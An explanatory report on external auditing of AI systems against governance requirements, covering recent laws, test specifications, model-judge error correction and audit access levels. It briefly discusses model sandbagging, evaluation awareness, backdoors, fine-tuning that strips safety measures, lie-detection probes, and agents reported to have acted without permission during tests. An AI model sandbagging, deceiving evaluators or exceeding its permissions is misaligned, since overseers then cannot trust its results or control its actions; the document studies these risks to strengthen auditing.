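# Testing from the outside whether an AI system meets governance requirements, and when to argue for built-in compliance mechanisms instead

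## The system, the requirements and the outside evaluator

In external testing, someone outside the company that developed an AI system tries to establish whether the system meets stated requirements. Users, insurers, investors and regulators have reasons to want such a check, since a developer that tests its own product has a commercial interest in the result. The practice is young. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, and that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer goods, company accounts or the food supply. An outside tester can run trials and infer from the results whether a system complies, or can argue for features in future systems that would let anyone check compliance directly. It is important to know when arguing for such features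 is the better use of effort.

### The substrate

The tester examines the substrate, the layer on which other companies build their applications. It consists of the model weights, the software that serves the model, and the chips that run it. The weights are numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The serving software loads the weights, receives requests, adds the developer's standing instructions, applies filters, connects the model to tools such as a web browser, and writes the logs. The chips hold the weights in memory and do the arithmetic. The answer a user sees is the combined result of all three parts, so a new filter in the serving software can change the answer even when the weights stay the same.

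A finding about an underlying model matters to every application built on it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training, every system built on it inherits them, and no single application shows them all. Suppose a hospital's booking assistant, a bank's help desk and a programming tool all run on the same weights. If a certain phrasing gets the model to explain how to break into a network, all three products may have the same flaw, and one change to the weights can fix all three. Brundage and colleagues call safety work at this level highly leveraged for that reason. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

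A clean audit of the substrate is weaker evidence about the applications built on it than a fault would be, because each application brings its own instructions, tools and data, and these can produce failures that the substrate does not show by itself. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits of the substrate alongside separate checks in high-risk settings, and they warn against "abstraction errors", in which an assessor judges the whole system from one component examined in isolation. A conclusion that was accurate on the day of the audit can also become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and software and users change their habits.

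### Evaluation, verification and access

Brundage and colleagues use *evaluation* for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Counting how often a system gives forbidden advice is an example. *Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the claim that the model answering today is the one the regulator approved. An assessment may include either or both. An *audit* is a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives others assurance about a claim or about compliance with a standard.

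Evaluation and verification can fail in different ways. An evaluation can measure the wrong thing, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A verification can fail because the evidence comes from the party whose claim is in doubt. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits partly by how little they depend on such evidence. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest level the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level 1 and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

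An *external evaluator* is a person or body outside the developer who tests the system or checks claims about it. An *embedded evaluator* is an external evaluator who works inside the developer with some of an employee's access. How much either can find out depends on the access the developer grants, often under individually negotiated contracts:

- *Black-box access* lets the evaluator send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
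- *White-box access* adds the power to inspect the weights and the model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer), or to fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
- *Grey-box access* gives part of this.
- *Outside-the-box access* covers documents, code, training data, logs and staff, as distinct from the model itself.

A *built-in compliance mechanism*, or hook, is a feature that engineers design into the substrate to record, prove or enforce compliance. Examples include a stop control and a log that reveals any later tampering. Some mechanisms rely on *attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware or software about what is running on it.

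### Four kinds of requirement

A governance requirement is a condition that a system must meet under a law, a standard, a contract or the developer's own published policy. Most of the difficulties of testing one show up in a single case, which is invented. A company hosts an agent service for business customers. An agent is a model that the serving software connects to tools and leaves to work through a task in many steps, opening files, running code and sending messages as it goes. The company has accepted four requirements:

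- **(a) Behaviour:** the service gives prohibited help in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests from a stated population.
- **(b) Identity:** the service runs the approved model and no other.
- **(c) Records:** the service logs every agent action.
- **(d) Control:** the service halts every agent on an authorised stop command.

Requirement (a) allows some failures but limits their rate. The evidence for it is a count over many *trials*, each a single test input or task run recorded as a pass or failure. The *failure rate* is the share of trials, drawn from the stated population, in which the system breaks the requirement. This rate depends on the population, so the requirement has to name one. Relying on this count also means assuming that the model behaves the same way in trials as in use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell tests from real use, threatens that assumption, whether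 or not the model acts on the difference. A related hazard is *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on a capability test, which can hide what a system can do.

The other three requirements allow no failures, so no number of successful tests can fully prove that the system meets them. For (b), the company could give the evaluator the approved model but switch customers to a cheaper one at busy hours, and the answers might look much alike. For (c), an action that was never logged leaves no visible gap, so the evaluator needs a second record of what the agents did. For (d), a drill can show that a stop command works on the agents in the drill, but the requirement also covers agents that other agents started and agents on machines nobody thought to include. Evaluation alone cannot establish much about these three requirements. The evaluator also has to verify facts about the serving software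 and the chips, and a well-designed mechanism could supply some of the evidence.

Recent events make (c) and (d) somewhat urgent. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute (a government testing body) and two leading developers disclosed in July 2026 that agents had acted without permission against real people and computer systems during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

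### Who may test, and who must

In Europe, the power to test general-purpose AI models belongs to the European Commission. The EU AI Act of 2024 describes these models as displaying "significant generality" and able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the Act has let the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the provider's documents leave its compliance unclear, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 101, a provider that breaches its obligations or withholds that access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluation under Article 92 could measure something like requirement (a) directly, but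 the Commission does not have to test any particular model, so regular checks are not guaranteed.

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer (roughly, a company training models at the leading edge). The sample included the EU but not the United States or China. As of 30 July 2026, only the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample had the power to act on their findings.

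American states began with disclosure rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups California's frontier AI law and New York's amended RAISE Act with parts of the EU Act as rules that have developers assess their own risks and report how they manage them. Two other California bills, in their 2025 versions, dealt with auditors but did not require developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 provided for state-designated private bodies that could certify developers, and AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a Virginia law on independent verification organisations likewise imposes no requirements.

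Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the third state law of its type and the first to make developers retain an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this duty applies to frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty a year later. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

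That audit has a narrow scope. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that predates enactment, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially done so. The audit therefore checks a company's conduct, partly against rules that the company wrote. If the framework promised a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an auditor could check that the developer had measured the rate and acted on the result, but the text doesn't require the auditor to send the system any requests. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Most prohibited help falls well below that threshold, so a customer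 of the example service would have to rely on the contract for most of its protection.

The text partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

A bill before Congress, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is more demanding. As introduced, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and sorts the larger developers into two tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would face an annual audit against their own framework, much as in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion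 in AI spending would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. That organisation would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are themselves adequate, and would report at least every six months.

Under the US House of Representatives bill, the verifier would have seven days to file a supplemental report after determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. This directly addresses the problem of stale audits raised above. The verifier would also have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill's weak point is its standard, which counts mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Trials can inform that weighing, but no number of them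 can settle it, whereas a count can settle requirement (a).

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. The original text would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November the bill's co-sponsor Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive, though the revised text had yet to appear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. At the start of December, *Panelists Debate Federal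 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation.

The federal government relies on voluntary commitments in the meantime. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that the president and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, committed to adopting internal controls on their models, having a team check those controls, and undergoing outside audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also lists board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after meeting officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December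 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor who starts on time may therefore spend the first month without standards for judging those controls.

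## Turning a requirement into a test that can fail

A system can fail a test only if someone has stated beforehand which result counts as a failure. Laws seldom do this. Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to have "appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" from December 2027, under the postponed timetable described in *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), but it gives no figure for any of the three. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) points out that anyone who tests against that phrase has to choose a number. If they put the number in a script without explaining it, outsiders cannot check the claim of compliance.

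### From a legal phrase to a written specification

Suppose requirement (a) of the example service began as a vague clause in the customer contract, where the company promised to maintain appropriate robustness against requests for prohibited help and to keep its safeguards under review. The evaluator first splits the clause into separate claims, because otherwise a good result on one half could pass for compliance with the whole. Trials can test the robustness claim, which is about how often something goes wrong, but sending requests to the service can't show whether the company's staff review its safeguards. The evaluator puts promises that allow no failures, such as requirements (b), (c) and (d), in a separate group.

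The robustness claim then needs a population of inputs. Paul and Nandy ran 200 attack prompts against an advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day, and 8 per cent drew out prohibited advice. Comparing that figure with a limit of 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests requires knowing what share of ordinary requests are attacks. For requirement (a), the evaluator might draw trials at random from all the requests that business customers sent in one month. Deliberate attacks would need their own claim and threshold.

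The definition of a failure has to be precise enough that two graders would agree on nearly every case. An agent can refuse in its reply and still leave forbidden instructions in a file it wrote earlier, so the definition has to cover files and tool calls as well as messages.

For the pass threshold, Paul and Nandy combine three declared numbers:

required pass rate = the higher of (floor) and (developer's claimed pass rate − tolerated decline)

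The claimed rate comes from the developer's technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If the example company's documents claim that 99.995 per cent of requests produce no prohibited help, the contract tolerates a decline of 0.005 percentage points, and the floor is 99.98 per cent, then the required rate is 99.99 per cent, which is the limit in requirement (a). At the advisory chatbot's volume, that limit allows about one prohibited answer a day. The formula's weakness is that a developer that claims a lower rate faces an easier test, until the floor applies, so the floor deserves the closest scrutiny.

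An observed rate below the limit may be luck, so the specification also states how much confidence a pass requires. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the assumption that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and certify the system only if the trials give strong enough grounds to reject that assumption. At 95 per cent confidence, a system that breaks the limit would pass at most one such test in twenty. Under this rule too few trials produce no pass, which the evaluator should report as an inconclusive result and not as a breach. (How many trials are enough is a separate calculation.)

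All of this has to be fixed before the first trial, because at so low a limit one reclassified answer can decide the result. If a third party holds a dated copy, both sides can show later that nobody moved the threshold. A finished specification for requirement (a) might look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | The service gives prohibited help in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests |
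| System | The named model version, serving software and standing instructions in use on the test date |
| Population | All requests from business customers in November 2026, in every language; trials drawn at random from the request log |
| Trial | One request, run until the agent stops, with every message, file and tool call kept |
| Failure | Any output that gives usable help with an activity on the dated list of prohibited uses, even alongside a refusal |
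| Grading | A model judge screens every trial; two people review each flagged case and a third settles disagreements |
| Pass rule | The trials rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or more at 95 per cent confidence, after allowing for failures the judge misses |
| Lost trials | The evaluator reports crashes and timeouts separately; if they exceed 1 per cent, the test is void |
| Not covered | Deliberate attacks, requirements (b) to (d), and the company's own review of its safeguards |

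Paul and Nandy wrote 43 pass-or-fail criteria of this kind for the Act's high-risk articles and tried them on two deployed systems. The criteria identified all twelve issues that manual expert audits had found. Assessing the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing flagged failures. Two systems are a small sample, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their "failures" are gaps relative to their own reading of the Act. Agreement with a manual audit doesn't show that a court would read the Act the same way.

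### Construct validity

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what the requirement means. Paul and Nandy's treatment of bias shows how much of that meaning a test can miss. The Act tells providers to examine data for "possible biases". In free text, these can be hidden in tone or emphasis. Paul and Nandy hold a request fixed, change one detail about the user, such as age band or region, and compare the answers on eight measurable features, including how strongly the answer recommends an action, its reading level and how often it adds a disclaimer. In the chatbot, three of the eight varied with the user's implied background. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the method will miss any bias outside those features.

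This test also reverses the pass rule for requirement (a). The system passes if there is no statistically significant difference, so a tester who sends fewer probes makes a pass more likely. Anyone adopting such a test should set a minimum number of probes or require positive evidence that any difference is small.

Many evaluators would rather reuse a public benchmark, a ready-made set of test tasks with a scoring method, than write a test from scratch. Several projects have tried to match benchmarks to European rules. An early one was COMPL-AI, a 2024 project by ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. According to *VERA* (2026), COMPL-AI derived eighteen technical requirements from the AI Act and linked twelve of them to public benchmarks, leaving six with no measurement. Its creators say it is not official auditing software.

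Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, worked in the other direction. They took 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks and had a language model label each one with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models tells developers to assess. By their count, 88.2 per cent of the questions bore on harmful manipulation, 1.7 per cent on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8 per cent on cyber offence and 0.4 per cent on loss of control. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research.

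Those zeros are weaker evidence about AI evaluation in general than they seem. The six benchmarks are mostly question-and-answer sets, and the researchers left out coding benchmarks, so the count omits tests in which an agent acts in a simulated computer system. The high figures are unreliable because they include questions that are poor tests of the properties they were matched to. A wrong answer to an exam question counted as evidence about a "tendency to hallucinate", although not knowing a fact differs from inventing one. Questions that describe a diagram in words counted as tests of handling images. Prandi and colleagues themselves criticise both classifications, and the examples show that labelling a benchmark as relevant to a rule establishes very little about construct validity.

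*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) measures which articles of the Act automated checkers cover, and warns that a checker that omits data governance or cybersecurity may steer users away from the safeguards the Act is meant to trigger. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7 per cent of all tasks and 42.2 per cent of safety and alignment tasks, where the most common fault was unreliable grading.

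The agent that produced these percentages is imperfect. When Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of one coding benchmark had independently set out to fix, it had found 14. The three places where the researchers looked for faults still make a good checklist for a new specification. Instructions can omit something the grader checks for, the test environment can lack a tool the task needs, and the grading can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones.

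For requirement (a), a public benchmark could at most supplement trials drawn from the service's own traffic, because its tasks would come from the wrong population even if every one were sound.

### What the developer has to supply

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) sets out design goals for an automated "Inspector" that would judge at any moment whether a system complies with a given law. Nobody has built one that meets them all. The information an Inspector uses has to be comprehensive, concurrent and attestable, and these goals apply equally well to a human evaluator.

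Comprehensive information covers everything that bears on compliance. For the AI Act, that includes how the provider governs its training data, how people oversee the system, how accurate it is, and what use the provider intends, since the intended use determines which rules apply. Gaps in this information tend to produce wrong passes, because an evaluator cannot count a breach without seeing evidence of it. An evaluator with only black-box access to the example service has to ask the company for the request log that defines the population, the standing instructions, the agent logs, the incident records and the training-data documents.

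Concurrent information describes the system as it is now. Three times in six weeks, the operators of Paul and Nandy's chatbot rebuilt the collection of documents it searched. Its rate of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent, and none of the rebuilds triggered a new assessment. A specification that lists only the model version would not have recorded these changes, so the one above also lists the serving software and the test date.

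Information is attestable if the evaluator can confirm that it is accurate, even when it comes from someone with a reason to distort it. Marino and Lane describe doing this remotely, without direct access to what is being checked, as an open problem. Automated checks often don't confirm accuracy. For example, one of Paul and Nandy's criteria is met if the model supplier's summary of its training data exists and is machine-readable, whether or not the summary is true. The request log in the example has the same weakness, since the company could remove awkward requests before handing it over. The evaluator could compare the log with a few customers' own records of what they sent.

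### Grading with a model judge

Tens of thousands of trials are too many for people to read, so evaluators commonly use a model judge, a second language model that marks each trial as a pass or a failure. Two numbers describe its errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean trials that it leaves alone. (Some papers treat a correct answer as the "positive" result, which swaps the two.) The rate at which the judge flags trials mixes caught failures with false alarms:

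observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for imperfect screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges. Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.99 flags 1.5 per cent of trials. The true failure rate is (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.56 per cent. In 10,000 trials, there would be about 56 real failures. The judge would catch about 50 of them, miss about 6, and wrongly flag about 99 other trials. About two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, and the uncorrected rate would be nearly three times the true rate.

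The evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label a calibration set and comparing their labels with the judge's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example from a different task, deciding whether two review comments make a similar point. The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the human label on 61 of 70 similar pairs (an estimated sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (an estimated specificity of 0.968). The final rate has to account for the uncertainty in such estimates, and Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that does this.

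The calibration set should come from the system under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the same judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator in the correction was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, so the correction would magnify an error in the observed rate nearly threefold for the first and about elevenfold for the second. An evaluator who calibrated on one model and tested the other could reach a confident wrong answer.

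How well an LLM judge performs also depends on the material. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges do better on explicit harms such as violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-checked samples and found that judges did only slightly better than chance on average when facing adversarial attacks. On ordinary test sets, they usually agree closely with people. Dussert asked four small models to apply regulatory criteria to 49 annotated cases. They agreed with the annotations between 51.5 and 69.1 per cent of the time, and changing the order of the questions cut agreement by up to 25 points. Larger models may do better, but it is safer to ask a judge whether an output meets a concrete definition of failure than whether it complies with a law.

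### When the limit is below the judge's error rate

The correction works tolerably when failures are common, but requirement (a) concerns failures that are far rarer. Given 10,000 clean trials, the judge with specificity 0.99 still raises about 100 false alarms. Feng and colleagues convert a limit on the true rate into a limit on the flagged rate, and for this judge a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1.0089 per cent. A service exactly at the limit would therefore produce about 101 flags, compared with about 100 for a flawless one, while chance alone moves the count by about 10 either way.

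More trials would make the count more precise, but the judge's false-alarm rate would still be uncertain. With 1,000 clean calibration cases, the standard error on a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is about 0.3 percentage points, some thirty times the limit being tested. The main example in Feng and colleagues' paper uses a limit of 25 per cent, where an error of that size matters much less.

For requirement (a), people therefore have to review every flagged case. If they judge correctly, their review removes the false alarms, and the correction simplifies to dividing confirmed failures by the judge's sensitivity. The judge misses a tenth of failures, so one confirmed failure in 10,000 trials suggests a true rate of about 1.1 in 10,000.

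Reviewing flagged cases cannot recover the violations a judge misses, so it is better to choose a judge that errs towards raising alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge grading agents with memory raised 112 false alarms and missed only 2 unsafe answers. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tested judges on human-rights violations, found three that missed more violations than they raised false alarms. One missed at least fourteen violations for every false alarm when it was given no worked examples.

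Sensitivity is hard to measure when real failures are this rare, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged trials would almost never contain one. Testers can instead plant known violations among the trials and count how many the judge catches. The planted violations have to resemble what the service would really produce, or the test will overstate the judge's sensitivity.

A judge can also notice a failure that never reaches the final count. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automated gate, the check that decides whether a conversation passes, flagged none. The judge had often described such problems in its notes. Its scoring sheet covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the ordering and confirmation faults under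 brand voice, and the gate didn't read those scores. Because the gate's sensitivity was zero, no formula could recover the true defect rate from its results. Before the main test, the evaluator of the example service should follow a few planted violations from the agent's output to the final tally.

### Duties of process

The other half of the contract clause, the promise to keep safeguards under review, is still untested. A service could go a month without giving prohibited help even if nobody at the company reviewed the safeguards. Paul and Nandy leave duties of this kind out of their automated criteria: quality management under Article 17 of the AI Act, the conformity-assessment procedure under Article 43 and registration under Article 49. They also assume that someone has already decided whether the system counts as high-risk, which is a legal judgement. The Illinois audit likewise concerns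 a developer's conduct.

Evidence about conduct comes from people and records. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each role, and a rubric that grades the organisation's practices against stated best practice. They tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about them. The results were encouraging, but the researchers do not claim to have shown that better process leads to better behaviour.

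A process check can still have a clear failure condition. For the example service, the evaluator could pick three incidents from the past year and ask for the dated review of each, the name of the person who decided what to do, and the change that followed. The specification would define in advance one missing review as a breach. Some companies will produce tidy paperwork for reviews that hardly took place, so interviewing the named staff separately is worthwhile.

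## Choosing the access a test needs

The evaluator needs the company's agreement to interview the staff who reviewed an incident, see the request log and the agents' files, and get nearly everything else in the specification for requirement (a). Companies have some good reasons to refuse. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that even an ordinary programming interface can let outsiders extract training data or copy a model's abilities, and that deeper access may expose trade secrets and personal data. An evaluator may spend months negotiating for full access but may be unable to reach a verdict with too little, so it helps to know the least access needed to test each kind of requirement.

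### The dispute over black-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that sending inputs and reading outputs does not reveal enough about a model. A model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger, such as those caused by a backdoor, a concealed trigger that makes a model misbehave. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of them can prove that a model has none.

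White-box access allows a stronger search for failures. Gradients measure how much each small change in the input would alter the output, so an evaluator who can compute them can steer an input step by step towards a failure. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back dangerous abilities that the developer tried to train away. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

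Inspecting activations can give some evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier cannot predict from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't using that information. This inference depends on the quality of the classifier, since a weak one would also miss information that is there.

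Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms commercially, replied on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She concedes that black-box methods cannot show which component is at fault and that they explain decisions badly. She doesn't count either as a flaw, because in her view an auditor's job is to find out whether a system harms people, and repairing it is an engineer's job. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find repairable faults. She uses all the historical data she can get, rather than guessed inputs, to see how the system treated actual people. If it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not care how it reasons.

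Much of the disagreement comes from the systems each side has in mind. O'Neil writes about systems that have already made decisions about people, where the harm shows up in the results. Casper and colleagues also worry about failures that may not have happened yet, which no archive of past requests would contain. O'Neil's method needs more than black-box access. It uses historical records from the company's files, which are outside-the-box evidence, and she gets them from willing companies or through regulators who demand them. A developer cannot tune a system to do better on decisions the system has already made, but the developer could falsify or withhold the records.

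Testing requirement (a) is close to O'Neil's kind of audit, since an evaluator can use a random sample of real requests to put an upper bound on the failure rate without looking at the weights. A requirement that no phrasing ever extract prohibited help would be much harder to test from outside, and the evaluator would want access to gradients to search for a phrasing that does.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They argue that it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries less risk than deeper access. They go too far in adding that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the model doesn't recognise the test and the company serves its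 customers the same system it gave the evaluator.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues tested this experimentally by varying access, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the tool that analyses the answers). The tool is a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out the audit from examples labelled with the right answer. The researchers then score it on cases it has not seen. Their probes had between 500 and 200,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

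The lowest level of access gives a probe only the model's output. The next level adds the raw scores behind that output, which for a language model are word probabilities. Further levels add the activations of the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.

Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of access, data and compute 64 times with different random seeds. Connecting the combinations that perform equally well gives a curve that shows how much of one resource can replace another. An evaluator who cannot get activations could use such a curve to see whether more queries would make up for the lack.

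**Fairness gaps.** One task was to estimate the difference in a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. During training they rewarded the gap in some and penalised it in others, so the gaps varied widely. The probe based each estimate on 4 to 100 queries. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

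This is what we would expect from O'Neil's argument. The gap is a property of the outputs, so the main difficulty is sampling error, which an evaluator can reduce by including more people, without access to the model's activations. For yes-or-no decisions, the standard error of the gap is at most 0.10 with 50 people in each group and at most 0.01 with 5,000.

Access mattered much more when the developer manipulated the model's answers. The probe received a query and the response the developer reported for it, and had to classify that response as the model's answer to that query or to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. They chose each substitute response to reverse the model's actual answer while looking about equally confident.

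They scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A probe gives each response a suspicion score, and responses that score above a chosen threshold are flagged. The curve plots the share of manipulated responses the probe catches against the share of honest ones it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, ten manipulated and ten honest responses make 100 pairs, and if the manipulated response scored higher in 92 of them, the AUROC would be 0.92.

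With only the output label, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. A yes or no alone carries no information about the input that produced it. On average across the data and compute settings, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even with every layer visible, the average was only about 0.69, though it includes tiny probes and single queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

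A real auditor can use some tactics that the probe could not, such as comparing the reported answers with what customers received. Developers could also cheat more carefully than the one in the experiment, which passed on the activations of the substituted input unaltered. They might alter the activations too, though Goyal and colleagues think this is harder than flipping a label.

For the last task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used four language models with publicly available weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are parameters in billions). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included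 the question and the reply but not the instructions.

On average, 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer. Using 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer gave 0.98. Nearly all the benefit of access to hidden layers came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

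AUROC from the reply text alone was 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral too little access. Mistral was also the only model on which more data could make up for missing layers.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and every layer, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The unfamiliar lies included denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose, and changing the answer the model gives under neutral conditions. When models lied by switching answers, the probes did no better than guessing (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral), and access to hidden layers made them slightly worse. Extra transcripts usually made them worse too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned to detect signs of a model following an instruction to deceive, which may not appear in other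 lies.

Even with an AUROC of 0.98, a probe has the same trouble with rare failures as a model judge. If the suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a probe this accurate that catches 90 per cent of lies will also flag about 5 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, the probe would catch 9 of the 10 lies in 10,000 replies and raise about 520 false alarms. Reviewers can use activations to decide where to look first, but at this level of accuracy they cannot use them to certify that a model is honest.

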